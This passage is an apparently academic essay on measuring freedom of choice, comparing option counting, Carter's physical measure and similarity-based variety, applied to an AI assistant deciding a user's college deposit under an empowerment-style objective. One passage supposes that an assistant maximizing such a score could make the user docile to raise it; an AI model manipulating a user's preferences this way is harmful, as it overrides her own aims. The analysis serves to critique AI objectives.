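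Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, defends a similar condition by arguing that being forced into a good outcome may be better overall than being forced into a bad one, but the difference can't lie in the value of the person's freedom of choice, since neither situation offers any. Gustafsson's condition concerns how *valuable* the freedom is for its own sake, while Pattanaik and Xu's concerns how *much* of it there is. Gustafsson also argues only that the condition would hold if freedom of choice were valuable for its own sake, and uses it with other conditions to argue that freedom of choice is not valuable in this way.

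Foster is less sympathetic. He reads the theorem as showing how little we can do when we know nothing that distinguishes one option from another. In that situation, the fact that counting ignores quality is no great objection to it. But if we know what the person prefers, anyone who still treats all single options alike has to explain why her preferences should make no difference. Ignorance is therefore a much better excuse for an AI assistant that met Ana this morning than for one with access to years of her messages.

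### The same premise in an AI objective

Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom has the same consequence for single options. It requires a person's power to depend only on how many of her possible goals are attainable to each degree. Suppose, as in their examples, that each outcome is its own goal. If Ana can attain only the splendid life and Ben only the ruinous one, each has a capability of 1 for one goal and 0 for the others, so both have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power.

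Neutrality is in one way a stronger premise than no-choice indifference, since it applies directly to sets of every size. Pattanaik and Xu had to use independence to extend equality from single options to larger sets. Heitzig and Potham also have their own monotonicity and independence axioms, which helps explain why their metric ranks sets of guaranteed outcomes by how many they contain.

Their main addition is the treatment of chance. Pattanaik and Xu assumed that people get whatever they choose, and Foster reports that Walter Bossert criticized them for this. Foster also suggested an extension in which an option belongs to a set to some degree v between 0 and 1, and conjectured that similar axioms would lead to a sum of the form

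F = Σ f(v)

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Heitzig and Potham's metric has this form inside its logarithm, with the capability C in place of v and C^ζ as the function. Unlikely goals therefore count for less than likely ones, but bad goals still count for as much as good ones. With ζ = 2, a 95% chance of attaining the ruinous life adds about 0.90 to the sum, and a 90% chance of attaining the splendid one adds 0.81.

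Heitzig and Potham mention that the system could instead start out ignorant of a person's goals, estimate their probabilities from what it observes, and replace the plain sum with an expected value. Suppose it assigned a 60% probability to music being Ana's goal and spread the remaining 40% over her eleven alternatives. If every option is certain once she chooses it, paying the deposit scores 0.6 and keeping the savings scores 0.4, so the assistant pays the deposit. If the probabilities were equal, the system would be counting options again, much as can happen in the economic theory when all preference orderings are treated as equally likely. Using estimated probabilities would make the system more useful to people with clear aims, but it would give up Neutrality, and the system would no longer be agnostic about goals.

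### From freedom to well-being

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about freedom. If we instead read A ≽ B as "having A is at least as good for the person as having B", the theorem's premise of no-choice indifference implies that all lives are equally good for the person living them. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all reject this, as they did for the grass-counter's two lives.

If we keep the original reading, no-choice indifference may be true, but we can conclude only that Ana would have more *freedom* if she kept her savings. To conclude that keeping them is better for her, we need a further premise that links freedom to well-being. Van Hees similarly separates how much freedom someone has from how valuable it is, and thinks preferences matter only for the value.

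People also judge freedom and welfare differently. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare 15 pairs of menus of hospitals on behalf of other people. They judged which menu in each pair offered more freedom of choice, which contained the best hospital, and which was better all things considered. When judging freedom, a large majority answered as if they were using rules based on the number of hospitals. When judging which menu was better overall, rules based on quality were the most common, though people varied a lot.

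Many participants valued freedom for more than the hospital it would lead to. More than 80% at least once preferred a menu they considered freer even though its best hospital was no better than the best on the other menu, and sometimes worse. They did so in 48% of the cases where this was possible. These judgments concern small menus and overall value, so they don't establish that freedom is part of well-being, but they suggest that many people would find a link between the two plausible.

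If more freedom *always* made a person better off, Ben would be better off than Ana as soon as he had a second ruinous job to choose from. It is much easier to believe that more freedom makes a person better off when everything else is equal. But that premise does not support the assistant's decision, because keeping Ana's savings also takes away the life that may be best for her.

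## What counts as one option

Suppose Clara can spend Saturday at a concert or on a hike, and David can only take a bus ride to the coast. Clara has two options and David has one. But the bus has 40 free seats. If each bus seat counts as a different outcome, David has 40 options and Clara still has two. If the 500 free seats in the concert hall also count, Clara has 501 options and is ahead again.

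Neither person's Saturday changed between these counts. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem cannot settle which count to use, because its axioms apply to options that have already been divided up. If the bus ride is one option, no-choice indifference implies that it offers the same freedom as the concert alone. If it is forty, monotonicity implies that the front seat and the back seat together offer more freedom than the front seat alone. Two people can therefore accept all three axioms and still disagree about whether Clara or David has more freedom. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that theories of choice and action usually start from a well-defined set of options, and that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option.

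A comparison between two sets of options stays the same however finely we divide the options only if one set contains everything in the other and something more. Dividing a shared option then adds the same number to both sets, so the larger set stays ahead. But if each set has an option that the other lacks, we can put either set ahead by dividing the option that only it contains. This is true in Ana's case, because the music college is not among her eleven alternatives. If the assistant's records distinguish twelve combinations of instrument and second subject at the college, but treat each of the other jobs and courses as one option, the college gives her twelve options and the assistant pays the deposit.

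This looks unfair to nursing, which has its own specialisms. But it is hard to say what it would mean to divide everything equally finely. We can divide bus rides and concerts by seat number, but we would have to divide hikes by path or pace. To say that dividing by path is as fine as dividing by seat, we need a measure of how much outcomes differ, which a plain count was supposed to make unnecessary.

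### The grain of a world model

An AI system can count only the states distinguished by its *world model*, its internal model of how the world can be and how actions change it. If the model records only what people do on Saturday, Clara's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit and David's is 0. If it also records seats on buses, David's rises to log₂ 40, or about 5.32 bits, and Clara's stays at 1.

In a small test world, the designer explicitly chooses how finely to divide outcomes. Every open square was a possible goal in Heitzig and Potham's experiment with the locked door, so the size of the squares determined how many goals lay behind the door. Halving the width of every square would turn each one into four, which would add log₂ 4 = 2 bits to every region's score and leave their order unchanged. Halving the squares in only one room would make that room more valuable to reach. We have no obvious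 reason to expect a model that learns its own states from data to divide the world evenly. If its training data covered office work much better than crafts, it might separate thirty kinds of clerical job but treat carpentry and bricklaying as one, an error that would be hard to notice because nobody chose it.

Heitzig and Potham's objection to using single states as goals, that they "would not behave well under world model refinements", comes without an example, but their formula for power provides one. Suppose Clara can choose the concert or the hike for certain, which gives her 1 bit of power if the model distinguishes only these two outcomes. Now let the model also record whether it rains, which has a probability of one half. There are four final states, and she can give any one of them a probability of only ½. With ζ = 2, her power falls to 0 bits, the same score as for a choice between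 two coin tosses. More generally, if she can choose among k outcomes and the model also records which of n equally likely things happens by chance,

I = log₂ k − log₂ n

Recording a detail that people control, such as the seat, raises their score, and recording one they don't control lowers it, even though neither changes what they can do. Empowerment has only the first of these faults. Clara's empowerment stays at 1 bit when the model records the rain, because her choice carries no information about the weather.

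Making each goal a *set* of states removes both faults, as long as the list of goals stays fixed. The goal "Clara has gone hiking" covers hiking in the rain and in the sun. But whoever draws up the list must decide whether hiking in the sun is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may be much broader than others.

The alternative in their 2026 appendix, which derives the goals from the states, depends on grain in further ways. Their formula counts each route to a state as a separate goal, so reaching the concert on foot and reaching it by tram count as two. The result also depends on the number of time steps. Suppose a bus passenger has no choices left and is certain to pass through every state along the road. Ignoring discounting, if the model records only her arrival, the formula gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because her starting state also counts as a goal. If the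 model records 31 moments of the same ride, she gets log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent testers to attack their whole approach. They list possible faults, including the model's level of granularity and the choice of goals, that could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate world models and so to wishful thinking. This risk is serious for an objective that counts options, because its score can rise even when nobody can do anything new.

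### Broome's principle

The natural remedy is to divide outcomes only where the difference matters. The philosopher John Broome proposed such a rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991), as part of an argument about consistent preferences. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice can explain that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Splitting "home" into "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down the mountains" removes the circle, because he ranks the first highest and the second lowest.

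But splitting outcomes can remove any circle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is consistent too, and transitivity then rules out nothing. Broome therefore proposes that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. On this principle, Maurice may split his outcomes if staying at home really would be cowardly, and Herb presumably may not.

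Broome also gives a second version, which keeps the finely divided outcomes but requires people to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a justifier. Filipović reports that Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition. That may be right for the consistency of preferences, but the two versions give different counts, and anyone counting options needs the first. If the seats do not differ in a justifier, David has one bus ride on the first version and forty on the second, all of which he must rank equally.

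Under Broome's principle, counting someone's options requires value judgments. To find out whether David has one option or forty, we have to judge whether there could be a good reason to prefer one seat to another. For most people there isn't, but for someone who gets travel-sick there may be. The count is therefore not value-free, but it doesn't require a full ranking of lives. We can see that nursing and carpentry differ in ways worth caring about without knowing which would be better for Ana. The count could still be value-neutral if the rival theories of well-being accepted the same justifiers.

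Filipović objects that we often cannot identify the justifiers without arguing in a circle. Suppose Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly because he had turned down the real ones. This feeling is a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. But to know whether it does, we seem to need to know first whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two ways of staying at home as different. If his feeling counts, it is hard to say why Herb's dislike of Fiat next to Volkswagen should not. If it doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Filipović adds that the answers depend on context, since what people consider cowardly varies between cultures.

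Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the more permissive view that the description of a choice should include everything relevant to the person choosing, and that decision theory provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. This suits followers of David Hume, who think that no preference is irrational on its own. Filipović replies that Herb's pairings are highly relevant to Herb, so this standard lets him split his outcomes too.

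The standard would give strange results if we used it to count options, which Mamou was not trying to do. A fussy passenger would have more options than an easygoing one on the same bus. An assistant could give Ana more options by persuading her to care about seat numbers. It would also have to find out what she cares about before counting her options, although the count was supposed to make that unnecessary.

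### How each theory divides outcomes

Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists disagree about which differences are justifiers. A thought experiment in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a clear test. Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick argued that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

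Suppose a woman can either raise a child or enter a machine that would give her exactly the same experiences. For a hedonist, the two lives count as one option because they do not differ in anything that affects her well-being. For a list theorist whose list includes knowledge and being a good parent, they count as two. For a desire theorist, they count as two if she wants a real child, and as one if she cares only about what parenthood feels like.

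One option set contains raising the child and the machine's copy of that life. Another contains two lives that are identical except that she eats vanilla ice cream in one and strawberry, which she enjoys slightly more, in the other. A hedonist counts one option in the first set and two in the second. A list theorist who uses only the goods that Parfit suggested counts two in the first and one in the second, because the flavour makes no difference to any of those goods. Although both theorists rank sets purely by the number of options, they rank these two in opposite orders.

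Choosing a theory of well-being doesn't fully settle how finely to divide options either. If Clara would enjoy the concert and the hike equally, a strict hedonist has no reason on her behalf to prefer either, so they count as one option under Broome's principle. The number of options is then the number of different levels of pleasure open to her. A hedonist can avoid this by separating any two experiences that feel different, but then slightly different views from two seats on the bus may count as two options. List theories have a similar problem. Equally good degrees in Greek and chemistry may count as one option if knowledge is a single entry, but they count as two if the list separates subjects.

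On a desire theory, the number of options depends on what the person cares about, which can include details that economists often leave out. Schwarz complains in a blog post that economists tend to describe outcomes as bundles of commodities, which leaves room for preferring an apple to a banana but not for caring about what is left for others. Idealizing desires can also change the number. The orphan raised as a monk may have no actual desires that distinguish cooking from gardening, even if his idealized desires would.

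### Outcomes that include the act of choice

Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving. Sen (1987) argues in *Freedom of Choice* that we should still distinguish them, because only a person who could have eaten is fasting. Sen writes x/S for choosing x when the available options were S. If the options shrink from S to T, someone who still picks x gets x/T, which is a different outcome, and people can care about the difference. Sen says he might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but if the government banned the others, he might read a banned one instead.

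A hedonist distinguishes fasting from starving only if they feel different, and a desire theorist does so if the person wants to go without food by choice. A list theorist can distinguish them by putting choice on the list, which would be natural given Sen's suggestion that choosing may itself be a valuable part of a life.

Including the choice in the outcome makes option sets harder to compare. Each outcome then includes the set it was chosen from, so different option sets have no outcomes in common. Adding a twelfth job to Ana's eleven alternatives replaces all eleven outcomes with new ones, each chosen from twelve. Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom, which concerns adding the same option to two sets, then no longer applies to any case. For the same reason, no set can contain everything in another and something more, so we also lose the one comparison that held however finely options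 were divided. Sen draws a similar conclusion about a standard axiom of consistent choice, which requires someone who picks x from a set to pick x again from any subset that contains x.

If outcomes include the act of choosing, it also becomes easy to count freedom twice. Sen points out that we can then value an option set by the one outcome the person picks, because that outcome already reflects the extent of the choice. Adding points for the number of options would count the same freedom again. The notation doesn't settle how finely to divide the options either, because S is itself a list of options. Before we can write down David's outcome, we have to decide whether he chose his seat from one option or from forty.

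### The finest description and the average

A designer could try to avoid these judgments by using the finest possible physical description of each outcome. Carter has defended a physical measure of freedom, though the economist Robert Sugden argues that no measure can be neutral. If position varies continuously, a simple count can't distinguish a one-metre bench from a two-metre bench, because both have the same infinite number of places to sit. To rank the longer bench higher, we have to measure length instead of counting, and to compare benches with evenings out, we have to decide how many metres count as much as a minute.

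A person also can't choose an outcome described in the finest physical detail. David can choose seat 14, but not the exact position of every molecule in his coat. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that a good description of someone's options should contain nothing the person is unsure of, but be detailed enough to tell all the available acts apart. Schwarz finds that these demands often conflict even in ordinary decisions, and the finest physical description clearly fails the first. Counting outcomes this finely also gives great weight to differences that don't matter on any theory of well-being. For example, Clara might have more physically distinct ways to spend an hour in an empty field than in a concert hall, but that isn't a good reason to send her to the field.

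If we average over many descriptions instead of picking one, the result depends on how we average and which descriptions we include. Take ten descriptions of Clara's and David's Saturdays, of which nine record only the activity and one also records the bus seat. Clara has two options on all ten. David has one option on nine and 40 on the tenth, so his average is higher, at 4.9. If we average in bits instead, Clara's average is higher, at 1 compared with about 0.53 for David. Clara would also win a majority vote of the descriptions, nine to one. But if two of the ten descriptions record the seat, David's average in bits rises to about 1.06, which is higher than Clara's. We therefore have to decide how many descriptions of each kind to include, and we could divide descriptions as finely as we could divide bus rides.

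Majority voting can also go in a circle, as Maurice's preferences do. If three descriptions rank three option sets in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two descriptions put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. We could instead average only the three counts that hedonism, the desire theory and the list theory would give. But we would still have to decide how much weight each theory gets, and treating two versions of hedonism as separate theories would change the result.

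The cautious alternative is to rank one set of options above another only when it ranks higher under every description. This avoids choosing weights, but if descriptions may divide any option as finely as we like, one set ranks above another only when it contains everything in the other and something more. The rule therefore does not determine whether Ana's assistant should pay the deposit, because the college and her eleven alternatives have no option in common.

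## Measuring freedom without judging its contents

The cautious rule leaves most option sets unranked. *A measure of freedom* (Carter, 1999), the first book about how to measure a person's freedom as a whole, instead uses a single description for everybody, in units of space, time and matter. Carter also argued that liberals need a measure that ignores the value of what people are free to do. If that argument is sound, it is the best available defence of an assistant that only counts Ana's options.

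### Specific and overall freedom

Ana may be free to do a particular thing, such as take up her place at the music college, and she also has a certain amount of freedom in total. Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal comparisons of freedom*, separates these two senses, which philosophers call *specific* and *overall* freedom. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka think that only specific freedoms matter. They hold that we protect speech, conscience and assembly because those freedoms help people to live well, or because protecting them shows equal respect (Cote 2021, *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*). If they are right, Ana's overall freedom does not matter in itself.

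Carter replies that freedom also has *non-specific value*, which does not depend on which particular things a person is free to do. Cote compares freedom with money, which someone can want more of before deciding what to buy, even though it is useful only for what it buys. So freedom can have non-specific value without being good in itself.

Carter gives several arguments for valuing freedom as such. One comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who observed that a man struggling against his chains need not have any further aim. Carter infers that the man wants to be free to do things in general. Liedtke (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice*, points out that the man may just want to see his family, so the example can't show that every prisoner values freedom as such. A second argument is that people's desires change and people make mistakes about what is worth desiring,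 so they have reason to keep options they can't yet see any use for. A third comes from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who thought that societies make progress when people are free to try things that nobody would have recommended. Carter also argues that being free to turn things down is part of being an agent.

In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), Carter says that if freedom is valuable as such, the value of an option set depends partly on how much freedom it contains. He argues that a measure of that amount therefore can't give extra weight to more valuable options, because it would then measure their value and not the amount of freedom.

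The argument from fallibility supports a weaker conclusion. Liedtke reports the philosopher Ralf Bader's suggestion that we can allow for future desires without mentioning overall freedom. Suppose a man dislikes techno but has a 10% chance of coming to love it. A techno club in his town is then worth about a tenth of what it would be worth to him as a fan. This calculation uses the value of one specific freedom, discounted for uncertainty. If we do the same for all his options, the result matches a plain count only when each option is equally likely to turn out valuable, and to the same degree. Even fallible people usually have some idea which options are more likely to be valuable, or would be more valuable, than others.

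### What the reasons for neutrality assume

Carter's arguments overlap with the five reasons for neutrality that Garnett collects: fallibility, knowledge, progress, autonomy and reciprocity. If one of these reasons presupposes a theory of well-being, a measure justified by that reason is neutral only for people who accept the theory.

*Fallibility* assumes very little. A hedonist can misjudge which job Ana would enjoy, a desire theorist can misread what she wants, and a list theorist can have the wrong list. But who is likely to be mistaken depends on the theory. If Ana's actual desires determine what is good for her, the assistant is much more likely than she is to be wrong about them, so it has a reason to ask her but only a weak reason to preserve options she has already rejected. On a list theory, Ana may be as mistaken as anyone else, so she has a stronger reason to keep those options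 herself.

The argument from *knowledge*, that beliefs about value must be open to challenge, is not stated in terms of well-being. But we still need a reason to want that knowledge, and an objective list theorist may value it for itself, while a hedonist values it only as a means to a more pleasant life.

Any of the theories can describe *progress* as a benefit in its own terms, but the benefit may go to other people. If Ana becomes a lighthouse keeper and hates it, her friends learn from her mistake. A state with millions of citizens can reasonably count such lessons as a gain, but an assistant acting only for Ana can't treat what her friends learn as good for her.

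*Autonomy* does presuppose a theory of well-being, at least as Garnett words it, since he calls acting on one's own values essential to a flourishing life. A list theorist can accept this as it stands. A hedonist has to reject the word "essential", and a desire theorist can accept the claim only for people who want to run their own lives. Carter's version draws on Immanuel Kant. As Liedtke explains it, we should treat people as the source of their own ends, and we fail to do so if we give them only the freedoms we consider important. This version concerns how to treat people, so it needs no theory of well-being, but it also does not imply that more freedom would make Ana's life go better.

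*Reciprocity*, the rule against forcing on people what they reasonably reject, is also a moral claim, and it holds no matter what makes their lives go well. So the reasons that depend least on a theory of well-being are also the least useful for judging whether extra options are good for the person who has them.

Garnett does not think these reasons are always decisive. He cites the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who accepts that we are fallible but points out that our judgements about particular freedoms very often prove correct. Garnett therefore wants the assessment to combine a count of options with their variety and the value of specific freedoms. How much each component matters depends on how strong we think the reasons for neutrality are. To rely on the count alone, as Ana's assistant does, we would have to think these reasons outweigh every judgement of value, however secure.

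### Carter's measure

Carter started from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who had taught him:

Freedom = F / (F + U)

On this view, a person's freedom is F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents them from performing and U is the number that other people do prevent. Someone with four unprevented actions and six prevented ones has a freedom of 4/10. Only other people can make a person unfree. If an earthquake closes the road to the nursing school, Ana is as free as before, but an AI system that counts reachable outcomes would record a loss.

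Carter kept the ratio but changed what it counts. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to refuse, but not to refuse and then walk home. So Carter counts *combinations* of actions that a person can perform together, and weights each one by the probability that nobody would prevent it. He also measures how large each combination is. He divides space and time into a grid of equal units and counts the units that the person's body, and the objects she moves, would occupy. The foreseeable effects of her actions count too. In symbols,

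Freedom = Σ (p × e) / Σ e

where the sums run over all combinations, e is the physical extent of a combination, and p is the probability that nobody would prevent it.

Liedtke takes an example from Carter's book in which two people walk to a shop, can steal a beer there, and can walk away afterwards. A policeman is following one of them and would stop her from leaving with the beer. Each of the three actions is open to both people, but not every combination is. Suppose that each walk has an extent of 10 units and taking the beer has an extent of 1:

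| Combination | Extent | Unwatched person | Followed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | 10 | free | free |
| Walk there, take the beer | 11 | free | free |
| Walk there, walk away | 20 | free | free |
| Walk there, take the beer, walk away | 21 | free | unfree |

The extents add up to 62, so the unwatched person has a freedom of 62/62, or 1. The followed person has 41/62, or about 0.66. If the policeman were only 60% likely to act, her freedom would be (41 + 0.4 × 21)/62, or about 0.80. The calculation doesn't depend on whether stealing beer is wrong or whether the beer is good.

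David's forty possible journeys to the coast on the bus cover almost the same stretch of space and time, so a physical measure might also seem to settle how many options he has. This requires counting the shared stretch only once. Under Carter's rule, as Cote explains it, if I can fire a gun with either hand and the bullet would follow the same path, that path counts once.

But if we apply the same rule to the shop, the policeman barely affects the result. The followed person can still take the beer and can still walk away without it. The one combination she lacks adds almost nothing new except the path of the stolen can. So counting whole combinations captures the policeman's effect but lets David's seats multiply the total. Counting shared stretches only once prevents that multiplication but mostly misses the policeman's effect. Kramer noticed a conflict of this kind, and according to Garnett,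 Carter replied that he would like to think the fault lay in his formula.

The size of the units can also change which of two people counts as freer. Suppose one person may use only the left half of a room for an hour. Another may use the whole room, but there is a 60% chance that a guard will shut her out for the hour. If the unit of time is an hour, there are two courses of action, left and right. The first person is free to follow one of them and scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.4. If the unit is half an hour, there are four courses, such as left and then right. The first person can still follow only one, so her score falls to 0.25, while the second person's stays at 0.4. Cote asks why Carter doesn't simply measure the total volume of space-time that a person and her effects could ever occupy. That would solve the problem of units, but it would again leave out the policeman.

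Steiner's ratio also conflicts with Pattanaik and Xu's premise that all single options offer equal freedom. Suppose two people can each do only one thing, but others prevent the first from doing one further thing and the second from doing nine. Their scores are then 1/2 and 1/10. Cote regards the premise as certain and therefore rejects measures that conflict with it. Steiner could reply that the ratio measures how heavily other people restrict someone, which can differ even between two people who have no choice. That is useful to know about a government, but it matters less to Ana, who has to choose from the options she has left.

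Nobody could carry out these measurements for a whole life, so Carter suggests a substitute, the market value of a person's possessions and skills. Money matters because it affects whether others will stop a person from doing something. If she tries to leave a bakery with a loaf she hasn't paid for, someone will probably stop her. Carter would refine this figure by multiplying it by a score for different types of freedom, though Cote sees no reason to multiply the two. An assistant that used the market value alone would maximize Ana's wealth and earning power, which few people would call a neutral aim.

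### Traffic lights in Albania

The best-known objection to measures of this kind comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's essay "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979), which compares Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it had far fewer traffic lights. Only some Londoners worship in public, while nearly all have to stop at lights every day. If we measure freedom by counting the acts each state prevents, Albania could be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that we judge restrictions on freedom by the importance of what they restrict.

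A defender of Carter's measure can reply that Taylor counted single acts instead of combinations. A red light delays a driver for a minute, and then she can go where she likes. An Albanian who held a religious service risked prison, so she lost almost every combination of holding the service and then living an ordinary life. The Albanian government also let very few people leave the country and banned private cars, which helps explain why there were so few traffic lights. If we measured all of this over a lifetime, we would almost certainly find more freedom in Britain.

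The reply gives the right ranking, but the ban on worship counts mainly because of the prison sentence that enforces it. Suppose the police instead broke up every service within a minute and sent everyone home unpunished. The ban would then prevent very little physical movement, and enough traffic lights would outweigh it. Carter could accept this result. He thinks specific freedoms have their own value, so a country could have more freedom overall and still be worse because it lacks a very important freedom. His view is consistent, but it means a government would need more than the measure to decide what to permit, and so would Ana's assistant.

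### Adding weights

Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) includes the importance of different freedoms in the measure itself. Like Carter, Kramer starts from physical extent, but he multiplies it by a factor that reflects value. Suppose two countries have the same total of possible action. The first prevents 100 units of worship and 10 units of driving, and the second prevents 200 units of driving. Without weights, the first country is freer, since it prevents 110 units against 200. If worship counts five times as much as driving, the first country prevents 510 weighted units against 200, and the second is freer.

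Kramer wants these weights to leave non-specific value intact, so he bases them only on values that freedom in general serves, such as autonomy. Carter says in Carter and Costella that he has never understood how this helps, because the extra weight on worship still reflects the value of being free to worship in particular, whichever further values we use to explain it. In *Freedom Without Trimmings*, Carter (2022) adds that Kramer runs into difficulties because he sorts freedoms into valuable and not valuable, while some seem to have negative value.

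According to Garnett, Kramer responds that "overall freedom" has two meanings, one purely quantitative and one partly evaluative, and that Carter begs the question by assuming that everyone is trying to measure the first. Garnett finds this reply too easy because the dispute is about what an *amount* of freedom is, and having more valuable freedom doesn't mean having more of it.

Garnett is right about amounts, but that doesn't tell us which quantity to maximize. Someone choosing between two bags of apples may sensibly care more about quality than number. Kramer's weights are a worse choice for anyone who wants neutrality between theories of well-being, because a hedonist has no reason to give worship extra weight for serving autonomy unless autonomy makes people happier. Carter's approach at least keeps that disagreement out of the measurement, so people can argue about it openly when they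 decide how much the amount of freedom matters.

### Why physics?

Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, argues that even a purely physical measure isn't neutral. He agrees with Carter that opportunity is valuable partly because it lets people develop in original ways. But to measure it, we have to impose some structure on what people can do, and any structure reflects assumptions about what they might normally want. Carter's measure is based on a view of the world as a collection of objects that change places. "But why privilege physics?" Sugden asks, in a passage that Garnett quotes, when a biologist or an artist would notice different changes.

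Using physics to measure freedom greatly affects which abilities count for more. As Cote explains, if one person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another can't, the first has more freedom in proportion to the region the avalanche would cover. A composer's ability to invent a new kind of harmony counts for little, because writing and playing the music moves little matter. On this measure, a demolition course could easily add more to Ana's freedom than a music college, though it is hard to think of a theory of well-being that values a life by how much it destroys.

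Carter replies that Sugden conflates two properties. A measure of freedom is *value-independent* if we can justify it without appealing to any values, and *value-free* if using it doesn't require judging what people do with their freedom. Carter accepts that his measure may not be value-independent, since people who care about autonomy and progress have a reason to choose a measure that avoids such judgments. But a measure chosen for that reason can still be value-free.

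Garnett thinks that this partly misses Sugden's point. Sugden knows that values lead people to measure opportunity. He claims that these particular values set a standard no measure can meet, because leaving room for ways of living that nobody has thought of requires a measure that is neutral between all conceivable outlooks. Garnett still sides with Carter. Our reasons for valuing room to develop are reasons for valuing a particular kind of room, so we can use them to decide which measure fits best. People can dispute whether the physical measure fits best, but that is a different objection from saying that measurement is impossible.

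On Garnett's answer, freedom can still be measured, but the right measure depends on why we want opportunities. If we want them because they may lead to a good life, physical extent is a poor measure, since Ana's prospects of a good life do not grow with the volume of space she could occupy. Carter used to call his physical measure value-neutral, but he now prefers "value-free". In Carter and Costella, he says that a measure of overall freedom must be value-free but doesn't need to be neutral to any high degree. So Carter, the leading defender of a physical measure, does not rest his case on its being neutral among theories of well-being.

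### Preferences come back in

Defenders of such measures also keep the person's own preferences out of the definition of freedom, because otherwise, as Berlin worried, a slave could become free by ceasing to want anything his master forbids. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in "Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom" (2007) that leaving preferences out also has odd consequences, and proposed a definition that takes account of people's intentions.

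One difficulty is that preferences still affect what other people prevent. Suppose a guard locks a prisoner's cell only when she wants to escape. If she loses that wish, the guard leaves the door open, and on Carter's measure she has become freer by changing what she wants. In a joint reply, Carter and Kramer distinguished the ways a change of preferences can affect freedom from the ways it can't. The prisoner's preferences are among the causes of her freedom but not part of what it consists in, since she would be just as free if the guard had forgotten to lock the door.

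This seems a good defence of the definition, but it is less reassuring when an AI system is maximizing the score, because the system can use any means that works. If people are more willing to give opportunities to someone docile, an assistant could increase Ana's freedom by making her docile. Leaving her preferences out of the measure removes one reason to change them, but it also means the assistant isn't penalized for changing them.

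### From an amount of freedom to a good life

Carter developed his measure for a theory of justice. He thinks people have a right to equal freedom. Equality alone would be satisfied if everyone had almost no freedom, so he also thinks they should have as much equal freedom as possible. A state that follows this principle needs to know how much freedom its citizens have, but it can leave them to decide how to use it. The principle doesn't address whether they end up happy, get what they want or achieve anything.

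Ana's assistant can't set that question aside, because it has to decide whether more freedom is worth the loss of the music college. Carter thinks that freedom tends to promote well-being, other things being equal, and Kramer agrees, at least up to some very high level. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, attributes to both Mill and Sen the stronger view that freedom is an important component of well-being. But even on that view, the assistant would need to know how much a unit of freedom counts against everything else that makes Ana's life go well. It couldn't work that out from a volume of space and time, because the answer depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would base it on how much pleasure the additional freedom is likely to bring her, a desire theorist on how much she wants it, and a list theorist on how important freedom is compared with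 such things as knowledge and beauty.

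## Variety and judgments of similarity

Neither a count of options nor a volume of space and time measures how different the options are. Pattanaik and Xu worried about this because a blue car and a red car seem to offer less choice than a blue car and a train, though each pair contains two options. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker, whom Garnett quotes, made the same point by saying that someone who could become a baseball pitcher or a poet has more freedom than someone who could become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position.

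Counting options ignores how much they differ, so in effect it assumes that they all differ equally. It treats two clerical posts in the same office as no more alike than a clerical post and a life at sea. Van Hees revised the independence axiom so that the effect of a new option depends on its distance from the options already in the set. Counting satisfies the revised axiom only if every option is equally far from every other.

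### Counting groups of similar options

In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting groups of similar options instead of single options. As Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, someone first has to judge, for each pair of options, whether the two are similar. Then

variety of A = the smallest number of groups that together make up A

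where all the options in a group must be similar to each other. The two cars form one group, and the blue car and the train form two, so the rule gives the answer most people expect. It would also change Ana's case if her eleven alternatives were all much the same clerical job. They would form one group and tie with the music college, so the assistant would have no reason to give up her place. But it would have no reason to keep the place either, because every single option forms exactly one group.

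The result depends on where we draw the line between similar and dissimilar. Take three jobs that differ only in pay, at £20,000, £24,000 and £28,000. If jobs within £5,000 of each other are similar, the three jobs form two groups, and removing the middle job still leaves two. With a limit of £3,000 the three jobs form three groups, and with a limit of £10,000 they form one. The rule also ignores degrees of difference. Van Hees points out that, under it, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

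### Measuring distances

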